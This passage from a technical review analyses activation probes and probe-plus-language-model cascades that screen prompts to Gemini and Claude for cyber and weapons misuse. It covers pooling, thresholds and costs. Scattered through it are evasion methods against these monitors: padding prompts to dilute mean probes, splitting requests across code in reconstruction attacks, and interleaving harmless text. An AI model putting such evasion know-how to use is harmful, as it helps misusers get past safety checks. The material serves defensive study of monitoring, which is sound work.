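| Rolling attention with 20 heads, window average | 11.37% | 5.19% | 1.0% | 50.58% |
| Rolling attention with 20 heads, MultiMax | 8.35% | 0.0% | 6.53% | 22.74% |
| AlphaEvolve | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% | 27.61% |

The ordinary attention probe missed 87.88% of the same long attacks, and the probes that take single-token maxima flagged between 7.76% and 82.14% of the long harmless prompts. The ten-head rolling probe avoids both failures. With one way of pooling, it missed seven of the 231 long attacks and flagged ten of the 812 long harmless prompts. With the other, it missed four and flagged fifteen. These differences are too small to tell which is better on long prompts.

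The probe in the second row is comparable to the earlier MultiMax probes because they all compute the same kind of sum when used and differ mainly in training. The probe trained with attention over the whole prompt flagged 43.97% of long harmless prompts, the one trained on single-token maxima flagged 7.76%, and the one trained on windows flagged 1.85%. Training on windows corrects up to ten tokens at a time in each prompt, where the suspicion scores are highest. This may train the probe more thoroughly than either alternative to give harmless tokens low scores. However, each figure comes from a single chosen seed, and MultiMax probes vary a lot between seeds.

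The rolling probe with window averages varies much less across seeds. Its median seed had a weighted test error of 0.027, the chosen seed 0.026 and the best of the hundred 0.022. For the ordinary attention probe, these figures were 0.038, 0.035 and 0.018. A developer without long validation prompts cannot tell which seeds will work well on them, so it helps if nearly all seeds perform about equally well. Kramár and colleagues chose this version for their further experiments because its error bars were narrower, even though the MultiMax version had a slightly lower test error.

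At the higher thresholds used in the team's second evaluation, the ten-head probe with window averages missed 9.96% of long attacks and flagged 0.37% of long harmless prompts. It also missed 16.71% of short attacks, about twice as many as before.

### Running the probe with a fixed amount of memory

A prompt of a million tokens produces a million activations of several thousand numbers each, and a probe that had to store them all before pooling would be awkward to run. Kramár and colleagues show that none of the storage is necessary. An ordinary attention head can update its average as each token arrives. Let Z be the sum of e^(r_j) so far and A the current weighted average. For a new token with attention score r and token score s,

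Z_new = Z + e^r

A_new = A + (e^r / Z_new)·(s − A)

If Z = 9, A = 1, and a new token has e^r = 1 and s = 6, the token gets one tenth of the total weight and the average A rises to 1.5. The head then discards the token's activation. The researchers store the logarithm of Z to keep it from growing too large for the computer's number format. The update works because the vector q that produces the attention scores is fixed after training. It would not work for a probe with several layers of attention.

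A rolling head needs a little more memory because it stores the attention scores and token scores of the last ten tokens, plus the highest window average so far. If each head keeps its own best window, ten heads store about 210 numbers in total at any prompt length, and computing time grows only in proportion to the number of tokens.

With the running maximum, a probe can also flag a text before it is complete. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested this in *When Do Model Internals Help?* on answers written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They compared four kinds of probe, all reading the model's 48th layer, and raised an alarm as soon as the score crossed a threshold.

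| Probe | Harmful answers detected | Safe answers with an alarm | Typical point of first alarm | AUROC on complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29% of the way through | 0.982 |
| Last token | 61.8% | 14.5% | 26% | 0.972 |
| Rolling means | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14% | 0.971 |
| Attention | 82.4% | 4.7% | 15% | 0.965 |

The rolling probe gave the fewest false alarms and the earliest warnings, and it detected slightly more harmful answers than the mean probe. It lost this advantage when the probes scored each complete answer once. At a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms on complete answers, the rolling probe's rate was 6.8% and the mean probe's was 3.9%. Windows seem to help most when a system checks a text repeatedly, since each check is another chance for a false alarm. Long prompts create the same problem, but Guan and colleagues did not vary length directly.

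### The design that AlphaEvolve found

The AlphaEvolve search arrived at a design without windows. Its final probe gives each token two numbers per head, a score and a gate, and multiplies them:

u_j = (p · y_j) × softplus(g · y_j), where softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z)

Here y_j is the activation after it passes through a small neural network, and p and g are learned vectors. The softplus function is always positive, so the gate can strengthen or weaken a score but never change its sign. If the first factor is 4, the product is 8.5 when the gate's input is 2 and 0.03 when the input is −5. The gate weights each token as attention does, but without comparing it with any other token, so additional tokens cannot dilute its weight.

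Each head then keeps both its highest and its lowest gated score, and the probe adds these up with learned weights. Kramár and colleagues describe the pooling but don't explain why the lowest score helps. It may help because some features indicate a legitimate purpose, or because it compensates for length. In a longer prompt the highest score tends to rise and the lowest tends to fall, so the changes roughly cancel if a head's weights add the two scores. They did not publish the learned weights, which would show whether either explanation is right.

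The researchers write that the AlphaEvolve probes were trained exclusively on short prompts. That is true of the parameters, but errors on long prompts influenced the choice of design. The search ranked candidates by the largest of several weighted error rates, multiplying the miss rate by 4 and the false alarm rate on ordinary short prompts by 200. An attention probe with the error rates from the main test would score about 3.5 on long attacks and at most 0.7 on anything else. If the starting probe behaved similarly, the search had to reduce misses on long attacks before any other improvement could affect the ranking, which would help explain why it found maximum pooling early.

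The search used long prompts of a kind that the main study reserves for evaluation. Kramár and colleagues argue that this did little harm, since the design also does well on other datasets with Gemma 2 9B. But those datasets involve no change in length, so they cannot show whether the search overfit to the long Gemini prompts. The figures of 4.76% and 1.72% are best read as the result of training on short prompts with some feedback from long ones.

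The team also compared test results before settling on the rolling probe, so those results partly informed the choice of windowed design. This is weaker feedback than a search over 2,500 programs provides.

### Whether any of the best designs is ahead

Kramár and colleagues compared designs using a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling existing results. They trained each design with 100 seeds and measured the validation and test error for each seed. For each design, they then repeatedly drew new sets of 100 from these results, picked the seed with the lowest validation error in each set, and counted how often one design's pick had a lower test error than another's.

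The rolling probe with window averages beat the mean and EMA probes every time, the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time, and MultiMax more than 99.9% of the time. It was about even with AlphaEvolve, winning 51% of the time, and with the MultiMax version of the rolling probe, winning 48%. The paper claims statistically significant gains over all baselines for all three top designs, but its table lists only "> 0.91" for the rolling probe's MultiMax version against the attention probe, which is below the usual 95% threshold.

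The simulation accounts for random variation between seeds but not for variation in which prompts ended up in the test. It also compares designs by their weighted error over nine test sets, which gives little weight to attacks in long prompts, so a design could be better at finding them without having the lowest error.

### Training on sliding windows

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues use windows during training and something simpler afterwards. Their probe first averages the token scores over the last 16 positions:

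z_t = (s_t + s_(t−1) + … + s_(t−15)) / 16

It then computes a cross-entropy loss at every position, as if each were a prediction for the whole exchange, and weights the losses by

w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / (sum of e^(z_i/τ) over all positions i)

with τ = 1. The weighting addresses the problem of harmless openings in harmful exchanges. Suppose a harmful exchange has one window in its harmless opening that scores −4 and one in its harmful part that scores 3. With equal weights, the average loss is 2.03, nearly all of it from the opening, and training would push the opening's score up. With the softmax weights the loss is 0.05, and the probe can go on treating the opening as harmless.

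In harmless exchanges, the same weights increase the penalty for isolated mistakes. If 999 windows score −4 and one scores 3, that one window gets 52% of the weight, compared with 0.1% if all windows were weighted equally. This matches how the system is used, since one high score anywhere is enough to stop an answer.

The softmax here is part of the training loss and isn't used afterwards, so long inputs can dilute its weights only during training. Among a million windows, the single mistake would get just 0.1% of the weight, so a developer who trained on very long exchanges would probably have to lower τ.

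In use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window, so the probe stores one number instead of the last 16 scores. Cunningham and colleagues did not try training with the moving average.

They tested smoothing and weighting, separately and together, on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of ordinary chats. Probes with neither smoothing nor weighting let the most attacks through, those with one of the two let fewer through, and those with both let the fewest through. The best probe, which read all of the model's layers, let through about 1.4% of attacks.

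Those exchanges were at most 20,000 tokens long, so the ablations show that windows improve a probe at moderate lengths but provide little evidence about million-token prompts. The researchers also mention that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did.

### The keyword criticism

He and colleagues, several of them also at Anthropic, examine that weakness and argue that probes for dangerous biology and chemistry react to isolated terms. An expert asking a legitimate question uses the same vocabulary as someone planning an attack, so a pooling rule that emphasises a few high scores flags the expert's question too. Adding more harmless examples from the field had not solved the problem, so they blame the pooling rule as well as the data. Their criticism covers the softmax-weighted loss, the MultiMax probe and the attention weights.

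Their remedy keeps the 16-token windows and changes the loss in two ways. The first averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows and compares this average with the label. An attack then needs eight high-scoring windows to count as detected, and training on a harmless exchange lowers all eight scores.

The second change is a penalty on uneven scores, which He and colleagues apply only to harmless exchanges. The penalty is 0.01 times a weighted variance of the window scores, where a window with score z has weight σ(z/2), so higher scores count more. Suppose a harmless exchange has three windows at −3 and one at 3. The weighted variance is about 8.6, which adds 0.09 to the loss. Four windows with equal scores would add nothing. They exempt harmful exchanges because the evidence in them may appear in separate places, such as a request and a later elaboration.

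At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the new method detected 35.55% more attacks than strong earlier probes in exchanges averaging about 3,000 tokens. This is a relative increase, so if an earlier probe caught 40% of attacks, the new method would catch about 54%. On general high-stakes conversations of about 300 tokens, the new method beat the earlier Anthropic method by at most 1.1 points of log-space AUROC, which gives more weight to performance at low false-alarm rates.

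The researchers also tested each change separately on chemistry questions. The values are log-space AUROC in per cent.

| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention (Gemini design) | 70.11 | 68.03 | 72.41 |
| Sliding windows, softmax-weighted loss | 78.93 | 73.45 | 76.41 |
| Top eight windows | 80.96 | 75.52 | 77.60 |
| Top eight windows, penalty on harmless exchanges | 81.68 | 76.22 | 78.14 |
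| Top eight windows, penalty on all exchanges | 80.95 | 74.69 | 76.95 |

Both changes helped on all three models, and extending the penalty to harmful exchanges undid its benefit. The individual gains were small, however. On Llama, results with the top eight windows had a standard deviation of more than 2 points across runs, as large as the gain from switching to them. The penalty itself contributed 0.5 to 0.7 points.

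The rolling attention probe, the best of the hand-designed probes on long Gemini prompts, came last in this table. He and colleagues reimplemented it for a different subject, and their test did not include a jump to extreme lengths. The probe may have done well in the Gemini study mainly because its performance drops so little on long prompts.

Professional conversations full of technical terms, especially long ones, still cause false alarms with the new method. They can produce many high-scoring windows in a row, and in that case requiring several windows to agree doesn't prevent a false alarm.

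### What agreement costs a brief passage

A probe that requires eight windows to agree can still detect a one-line request in a million tokens of code, because the windows overlap. Eight successive 16-token windows cover only 23 tokens, so all eight can come from the same sentence. But they can also all contain the same odd word, which could then affect all eight scores.

The table shows this for code that scores −0.5 per token, with all tokens in a window weighted equally. The middle column gives the pooled score for a 12-token request, about the length of the SQL question, where each token scores 4. The last column gives the pooled score for a single odd token that scores 20.

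| Pooling rule | 12-token request | One odd token |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| Best window of 10 | 4.00 | 1.55 |
| Best window of 16 | 2.88 | 0.78 |
| Top eight overlapping windows of 16 | 2.73 | 0.78 |
| Best window of 40 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Top eight windows of 16 without overlap | −0.08 | −0.34 |

None of these scores depends on the length of the prompt. Moving from one 16-token window to the top eight lowers the request's score by only 0.15, and it doesn't lower the odd token's score, because that token appears in 16 different windows. The gains that He and colleagues report are therefore unlikely to come from ignoring single odd tokens when the probe is in use. They may come from training, which now corrects the probe on eight windows per exchange.

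Their probe uses the top eight only in training. Once deployed, it smooths the 16-token averages again with a moving average that gives each new value a weight of 0.1. This lowers the request's score to 1.85 and the odd token's to 0.54, a larger reduction than the top-eight rule would cause.

Windows without overlap would require evidence from eight separate places. This would suppress isolated keywords very effectively, but it would also make the request hard to detect, since its score of −0.08 is only 0.42 above that of plain code. An attacker could then avoid detection just by keeping the question short. Window length involves the same tradeoff on a smaller scale, and at 40 tokens the request already loses most of its lead. He and colleagues also warn that an attacker could insert harmless text between the parts of a request so that no stretch looks consistently harmful.

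### What short windows miss

Evidence can also be spread too thinly for a short window to detect reliably. Suppose a harmful conversation of 1,000 tokens raises every token score by 0.1, and the scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, a mean probe would catch about 80% of such conversations and a ten-token window about 4%, because the mean uses all 1,000 scores and the window uses only ten.

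The Gemini results suggest this happens in practice. On attacks that Gemini had rewritten as narratives, the ten-head rolling probe missed 42.46% with window averages and 22.97% with MultiMax, which lets each head use a token from anywhere in the prompt. On attacks that unfold over several turns, it missed 26.25% and 22.01%, respectively. The differences were larger with 20 heads. A looser threshold may explain part of the gap, since MultiMax also flagged more harmless security questions (12.75% against 6.71%). However, it flagged slightly fewer ordinary short prompts.

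Some attackers deliberately spread a harmful question across a codebase, so that no ten tokens of the code are harmful by themselves. Cunningham and colleagues describe reconstruction attacks, in which innocent-looking functions each return one word of the question, and an instruction then tells the model to put the words together and answer.

A probe with short windows may still catch such an attack, because the window limits only which scores the probe averages, and each activation can depend on everything earlier in the prompt. If the model works out the hidden question while reading the final instruction, the activations there may reveal it. If it doesn't, a probe that also monitors the answer has a better chance, since Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often became detectable once the model began to answer. This doesn't help the Gemini probes, which monitor only the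 prompt.

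## Training on long prompts and handing doubtful cases to a language model

Window probes combine token scores differently but still train on short prompts. A developer can also keep the old design and train it on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues did this with their ordinary attention probe, which had missed 87.88% of the long attacks after training on short prompts. When its training included long prompts, it missed 1.34% and flagged 1.17% of the long harmless prompts. It also missed fewer of the attacks that develop over several turns (29.34%, down from 35.91%) and fewer of those rewritten as narratives (35.50%, down from 43.39%).

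The team probably measured the two long-prompt figures on a different sample from the one it used for the other probes. With 231 long attacks, three misses would give 1.30% and four would give 1.73%, so a miss rate of 1.34% is impossible. The false-alarm rate doesn't fit 812 harmless prompts either. Some of the long prompts may have gone into training. The improvement over training on short prompts is far too large for a different sample to matter, but differences of a point or less between this probe and the window probes mean little.

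### Why the training cost 22 times as much

Suppose each activation consists of 4,096 numbers of two bytes each (an illustrative width, since Google does not publish Gemini's). One million tokens then take up

1,000,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 8.2 GB

for one prompt at one layer. If the 3,175 short training prompts average 1,000 tokens, all of them together need 26 GB, about as much as three long prompts. Four hundred long prompts would need 3.3 terabytes.

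To train on short prompts, Kramár and colleagues load all the activations into the accelerators' memory once and pass over them 1,000 times. Activations from long prompts don't fit there, even on a large cluster, so the accelerators have to fetch them again on every pass. The first layer of the probe's network does only about 200 arithmetic operations on each number, which an accelerator finishes well before the next batch of numbers arrives. The team therefore attributes the extra training time to memory bandwidth.

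They used smaller batches so that the probe would need fewer passes over the data, and alternated between the short and long datasets to keep the mixture steady within each pass. A custom loading pipeline made the accelerators about five times as productive, but they don't say whether the factor of 22 already includes that gain.

The memory problem depends on the type of probe. A linear mean probe or a last-token probe needs only one vector per prompt, which is 8 kilobytes at this width and would fit easily in memory. Dilution would still weaken the mean probe. A last-token probe might benefit from training on long prompts, though the developer would still have to run the language model over every one. By contrast, the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses activations from every layer. With the 46 layers that Cunningham and colleagues use in their cost example, the activations for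 a single million-token prompt would take up 377 GB.

### When long training pays

The long-trained attention probe had a weighted test error of 2.38%, against 2.50% and 2.64% for the two ten-head window probes. The best of the second window probe's 100 seeds had an error of 2.2%, so these differences don't establish that long training is better. The long-trained probe's clearest advantage was on harmless security conversations, where it flagged 4.92% and each window probe flagged 11.48%. These percentages fit a set of 61 conversations, in which case the long-trained probe raised three false alarms and each window probe raised seven.

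Probes are small, so a company that runs a frontier model can probably afford to train one at 22 times the usual cost. The extra cost matters more when the company trains many probes. A sweep of 100 seeds would cost as much as 2,200 short runs, and a search over 2,500 designs as much as 55,000. Each new version of the monitored model also produces different activations and may need a new probe. Window probes trained on short prompts make most sense while the probe's design, its subject or the monitored model is still changing. Training on long prompts is easier to justify once these have settled and the company has enough labelled long attacks.

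The attention probe trained on long prompts also depends on the lengths used in training. If a later model accepted ten million tokens, the harmful tokens' attention scores would have to exceed the others by a further ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to keep the same share of the attention weight. A window probe's weights wouldn't change, but more windows would give it more chances to make a mistake.

A developer who trains a probe only on short prompts still needs long prompts to test it. At the illustrative width, activations for the 1,043 long test prompts in the Gemini study would fill more than 7 terabytes. The team spread this evaluation over many ordinary processors, each loading a random part of the data. However, testing requires only one pass through the data, instead of the many required for training.

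### Cheaper middle courses

No one appears to have published a test of whether probes trained on moderately long or artificially extended prompts work on much longer ones. Guan and colleagues, for example, capped the inputs to their probes at 1,536 tokens.

The Gemini study tested only one compromise, the AlphaEvolve search, which used long prompts to choose a probe design but not to train it. Using long prompts to choose among seeds might also help an ordinary attention probe, whose best seed trained on short prompts had a lower test error (1.8%) than the probe trained on long prompts (2.38%). Picking a seed by its test result exaggerates what a developer could achieve, but Kramár and colleagues also think that better validation data might lead to better choices.

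Anyone who artificially lengthens short prompts has to avoid teaching the probe that long prompts are harmful. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) document a similar error in probes for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. In the standard tests, a classifier that used only position in the conversation and text lengths, and no data from the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

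Adding matched harmless examples to the training data cut false alarms on injection-free copies of the attack conversations from 41–80% to 4–27% across six models. The added examples included such copies and harmless text formatted like an injection. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the probe still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications absent from training, false alarms stayed low, but detection depended on the model and the threshold.

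The equivalent for padded prompts would be to put a harmful and a harmless request into the same code at the same position, so that a probe could not infer the label from the padding.

### A cascade with two thresholds

A cascade uses the probe for clear cases and a language model for doubtful ones. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. The language model decides the cases in between.

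Such a system can make fewer errors than either of its parts alone. In this invented example, the probe has a threshold of 0 when used alone, and the cascade has thresholds of −2 and 1.

| Probe score | True label | Probe alone | Language model alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | harmless | correct | correct | correct (probe) |
| −3 | harmless | correct | false alarm | correct (probe) |
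| −1 | harmful | missed | correct | correct (language model) |
| 0.5 | harmless | false alarm | correct | correct (language model) |
| 2 | harmful | correct | missed | correct (probe) |
| 4 | harmful | correct | correct | correct (probe) |

On their own, the probe and the language model each make two errors. The cascade makes none, and it calls the language model for only a third of the prompts. This works because the probe's errors are on prompts that score close to its threshold, while the language model's errors are on prompts that score further from it. Real errors overlap more, but Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a language-model classifier's scores than the scores of two language-model classifiers correlated with each other.

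To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. They then let the probe classify the prompts with the lowest and highest scores, at each step extending the end of the range where the error rises least per call saved. The error may fall at first. They prove that a cascade can reach the lowest error without choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds. This helps security, because an attacker could resubmit a prompt to a randomised system until it got through.

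The cost of a cascade is

cost of the probe + f × cost of the language model

where f is the share of traffic that the language model has to read. Cunningham and colleagues calculate f from harmless prompts only, because attacks are a negligible part of real traffic. With their illustrative cost of 0.1% for a probe and a second stage as expensive as the main model, passing on 5% of prompts costs 5.1% of the main model's computation.

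This formula assumes that the prompts passed to the language model are of average length. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens and ten prompts of a million tokens. The ten long ones are 0.1% of the prompts but contain half the tokens. If only those ten give doubtful probe scores, the language model still has to process half the tokens.

### What the Gemini cascade achieved

Kramár and colleagues combined their selected window probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. The cascade had its lowest error, below that of either classifier alone, when it passed about 8% of prompts to Flash. An appendix puts this share at about 3% for the same operating point, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The paper also reports that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which would mean passing on roughly 2% of prompts if they are of average length.

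The evidence that the cascade is better is weak, since the confidence intervals of most operating points overlap. The intervals also measure different things, because those for the probes reflect variation between seeds but not the limited number of test prompts, while those for Flash reflect only the limited number of test prompts. The paper says in one place that the team chose the thresholds on validation data, and in another that the results come from sweeping the thresholds and plotting the test error. If the team picked the minimum on the test data, it somewhat understates the error.

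Whether the language models beat the probes depends on how heavily misses are weighted. In the main results, Flash has a weighted error of 2.04% and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%, both lower than any probe's. With less weight on misses, the selected probe has 0.88%, Pro 0.94% and Flash 1.32%. The case for a cascade depends only on the two stages making different errors, not on this ranking. Passing more than the optimal number of prompts to the language model raised the error again.

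### Language models as the second stage on long prompts

A cascade is of little use on long prompts if the language model also fails on them. The table compares the miss rates of Flash, Flash Lite, Pro and the selected window probe. All three language models received the same instruction.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
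|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 14.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% | 6.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% | 25.50% |
| Window probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 6.71% |

Flash and Pro did no worse on long attacks than on short ones. Pro missed more attacks than Flash at both lengths but also flagged fewer harmless security questions, so its threshold for flagging seems to be higher. Flash Lite, however, missed nearly five times as large a share of the long attacks as of the short ones, while its false alarms became rarer, much as they did for the probes that suffered from dilution. Many of the guard models that Chen and colleagues tested also lost most of their detection ability in much shorter texts.

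A cheap second stage can therefore cancel the benefit of a good first stage. If the window probe's score for a long attack falls in the doubtful range and Flash Lite makes the decision, the attack has roughly an even chance of getting through. A better instruction may not help much. The team tried eight other instructions, and none reduced both misses and false alarms, though it compared them only on short prompts.

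Even Flash isn't clearly better than the window probe on long attacks. It missed 14 of the 231, while the probe missed seven. Flash missed far fewer multi-turn attacks (13.51%, against 26.25%) and narratives (20.65%, against 42.46%), so the cascade's gains probably come mainly from those.

### Attacks that never reach the second stage

The language model can only correct the probe on prompts that it receives. In the earlier invented attack, 40 tokens score 4 each and all others −0.5, so a mean probe gives a prompt of n tokens the score

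−0.5 + 180/n

If the lower threshold is −0.3 and the upper one is 0.5, the probe flags the attack by itself below 180 tokens. Between 180 and 900 tokens, the language model decides. Above 900 tokens, the score falls below −0.3 and the system accepts the prompt as harmless without consulting the language model. Lowering the lower threshold far enough to catch the attack at one million tokens would also send a large share of harmless long prompts to the language model.

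The first stage limits what the whole cascade can detect. If it flags or passes on only 30% of long attacks, the cascade cannot detect more than 30% of them, even with a perfect second stage. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker who gets the weak first stage to score a prompt as clearly harmless also avoids the strong second stage. Padding is an easy way to do this to a mean probe because it requires no knowledge of the probe's weights.

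False alarms in the first stage do less harm, because the language model can correct them with extra computation. This favours probes that score single tokens or short windows, provided the system sends their high-scoring prompts to the language model instead of flagging them outright. The extra computation can still be large. With the attention-trained MultiMax probe, a language model would have to read 44% of the long harmless prompts in full. With the selected window probe, it would have to read 1.23% at the ordinary threshold, and more at a lower threshold for doubtful cases.

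### Probes in production

Google DeepMind uses probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this deployment, but they don't specify which probe design it uses, how often the probes flag prompts, or whether a language model checks the doubtful cases.

Anthropic has published more about its two-stage system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the second stage is a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. There is no upper threshold at which the probe refuses a request by itself. For each exchange passed on, the system combines the two scores (before the sigmoid) as

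z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The probe's score therefore still affects the decision after the second stage has read the exchange. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier −2, the combined score is 0.75, and the system would flag the exchange at a threshold of 0. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe, the exchange would not be flagged, because only the language model's output would count at that stage. Keeping the probe's score could help with long inputs on which the second stage is weak.

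From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without acting on the results. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, less than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe had passed on. An earlier cascade with a small language model as its first stage used eight times as much compute. The small model accounted for about 77% of that compute, and the probe that replaces it uses almost none.

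Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic and says the 0.05% refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's 0.38%. The comparison table in the research paper lists 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036% for the cascade without a probe. The new system therefore refuses somewhat more than that cascade, its immediate predecessor, but it needs less computation and is more robust. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, testers found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked on all the target questions.

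Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. Individual activations may be hard to manipulate, but padding defeated the Gemini mean probe without the need to alter the activations of the harmful request. The smoothing in Anthropic's probe should protect it from this kind of dilution, but the published results don't show whether it does. This is because the tests on stored attacks stop at 20,000 tokens, and Anthropic doesn't break down the results from live testers by length.

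## Setting the threshold and testing at the length of use

If a developer sets a probe's threshold on short prompts, the threshold will be wrong for long ones, in a direction that depends on how the probe pools its scores. The average score falls as harmless text accumulates, so the threshold is too high and the probe misses attacks. The maximum score rises as the prompt gets longer, so the threshold is too low and the probe flags harmless prompts.

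The table uses the invented attack from earlier, in which 40 harmful tokens score 4 on average and all others score −0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The average score also varies between harmless prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The maximum columns leave out this variation, which would hardly change them. The old threshold gives a 1% false alarm rate at 100 tokens, and the reset threshold gives that rate at each length.

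| Prompt length | Mean probe, old threshold: attacks caught | Mean probe, reset: attacks caught | Maximum probe, old threshold: harmless prompts flagged | Maximum probe, reset: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 1.0% | nearly 100% | 99.7% |

Resetting the threshold repairs the maximum probe in this example and does almost nothing for the mean probe.

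### How much harmless prompts vary

How well a new threshold fixes a mean probe depends largely on how similar the harmless prompts are. At 1,000 tokens, a reset threshold would catch 27% of the invented attacks if the harmless prompts' averages had a standard deviation of 0.1, and 99.9% if it were 0.01. A test that takes all its harmless text from one uniform source can therefore make a reset look like a complete fix.

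Real harmless prompts vary a lot even when they are short. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained a linear harm probe on Falcon-Mamba, a language model that uses a recurrent state instead of attention. The probe flagged nothing in two standard sets of quiz questions, but it flagged 21% of a set of harmless requests unlike its training data. An earlier version flagged 78% of harmless prompts wrapped in jailbreak templates, before the researchers added such prompts to the training set.

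The selected window probe in the Gemini study shows a similar spread at a single threshold. It flags harmless security questions at nearly ten times the rate of short coding prompts. A threshold that suits long codebases may therefore be wrong for long legal documents or long conversations about security.

### Thresholds that depend on length

The simplest remedy is to sort prompts into length bands and set a separate threshold for each. The attention-trained MultiMax probe in the Gemini study gives a rough idea of the benefit, since neither of its two thresholds suited both short and long prompts. If both evaluations used the same trained probe, applying the ordinary threshold to short prompts and the higher one to long prompts would have missed 8.35% of short attacks and 2.16% of long ones, and flagged 3.82% of long harmless prompts. The probe would still have raised more false alarms than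 the window probes.

A developer could also fit a curve to the thresholds at shorter lengths and extend it to longer ones. For normally distributed token scores, the maximum probe's threshold for 1% false alarms is 3.76 at 1,000 tokens and 4.25 at 10,000. A straight line through these points, with length on a logarithmic scale, gives 5.23 at one million tokens. The correct value is 5.11, so the estimated threshold is slightly too high and would produce fewer than 1% false alarms. The line would be about right if the scores had exponential tails. The extrapolation would fail if long prompts contained a different kind of text from short ones.

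Setting thresholds by false-alarm rate requires only harmless prompts. Almost all real traffic is harmless, so a developer can use unlabelled long prompts from users. The number needed depends on the target. If the threshold is just above the highest of m harmless scores, the expected false-alarm rate on new prompts is

1 / (m + 1)

An appendix to the Gemini study lists 202 long harmless prompts for validation, but the team did not use them to set the main thresholds. With 202 prompts, the expected false-positive rate would be 0.5%, but the true rate could easily be as high as 1.5%. A developer needs about 300 harmless prompts in each length band to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

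A threshold set on a small sample can miss its target false-alarm rate by a wide margin. Guan and colleagues used only 51 harmless answers to set their thresholds for complete answers. They aimed for 5% false alarms, but on new answers the mean probe gave 19.0% and the rolling probe 12.2%. If the 51 answers had been independent, a true rate of 12.2% or more would occur by chance in about 4% of such calibrations, and 19% or more in about 0.2%. Several answers may have come from the same prompt, which would make the effective sample even smaller.

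For probes that check an answer repeatedly while the model writes it, Guan and colleagues used each harmless answer's highest score to set the threshold. This accounts for false alarms accumulating over an answer, but only up to the lengths in the calibration set.

Raising the threshold with length also makes the probe easier to evade. If the most suspicious token in a request scores 4.5, the maximum probe in the example would flag the request at 1,000 tokens but accept it at one million. An attacker can choose the length, so the developer needs to know how high both harmful passages and harmless text score.

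Even without labels, a developer can sometimes spot a badly placed threshold from the share of prompts a probe flags. The Gemini attention probe flagged none of the 812 long harmless prompts. A developer who had intended a flag rate of 1% would have expected about eight flags and could have lowered the threshold for prompts of that length.

### How the Gemini study weighed misses and false alarms

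Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by minimising a weighted error,

(w_1·e_1 + w_2·e_2 + …) / (w_1 + w_2 + …)

where each e is an error rate on one set of prompts. The stated weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions and conversations. The validation data contained only short attacks and ordinary short prompts, so the quantity the team minimised was

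(50 · false-alarm rate + 5 · miss rate) / 55

Lowering the threshold reduces this error only if the miss rate falls by more than ten percentage points for each point the false-alarm rate rises. The team uses the weight of 2 only to score the finished probes, not to set the threshold.

The team first gave misses a weight of 1, which led to very high miss rates, then raised it to 5. The table shows how each weight affected the selected window probe.

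| Test prompts | Error counted | Weight 5 on misses | Weight 1 on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long attacks | missed | 3.03% | 9.96% |
| Long harmless coding prompts | flagged | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Short attacks | missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Short harmless coding prompts | flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | missed | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Harmless security questions | flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |

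Suppose a service receives a million long prompts, of which 100 are attacks. With the weight of 5, the probe would miss about three attacks and raise 12,300 false alarms. With the weight of 1, it would miss about ten and raise 3,700. The weight of 1 may be preferable if each flag blocks a user, but the weight of 5 is probably better if a language model checks each flag.

Changing the weight sometimes affected more than the threshold. For the 20-head rolling probe with MultiMax pooling, false alarms on long prompts rose from 6.53% to 19.33% when misses counted for less. A higher threshold cannot cause more false alarms, so the team must have ended up with a different trained probe under the new weight. For the selected probe, every error rate moved in the direction expected from a higher threshold.

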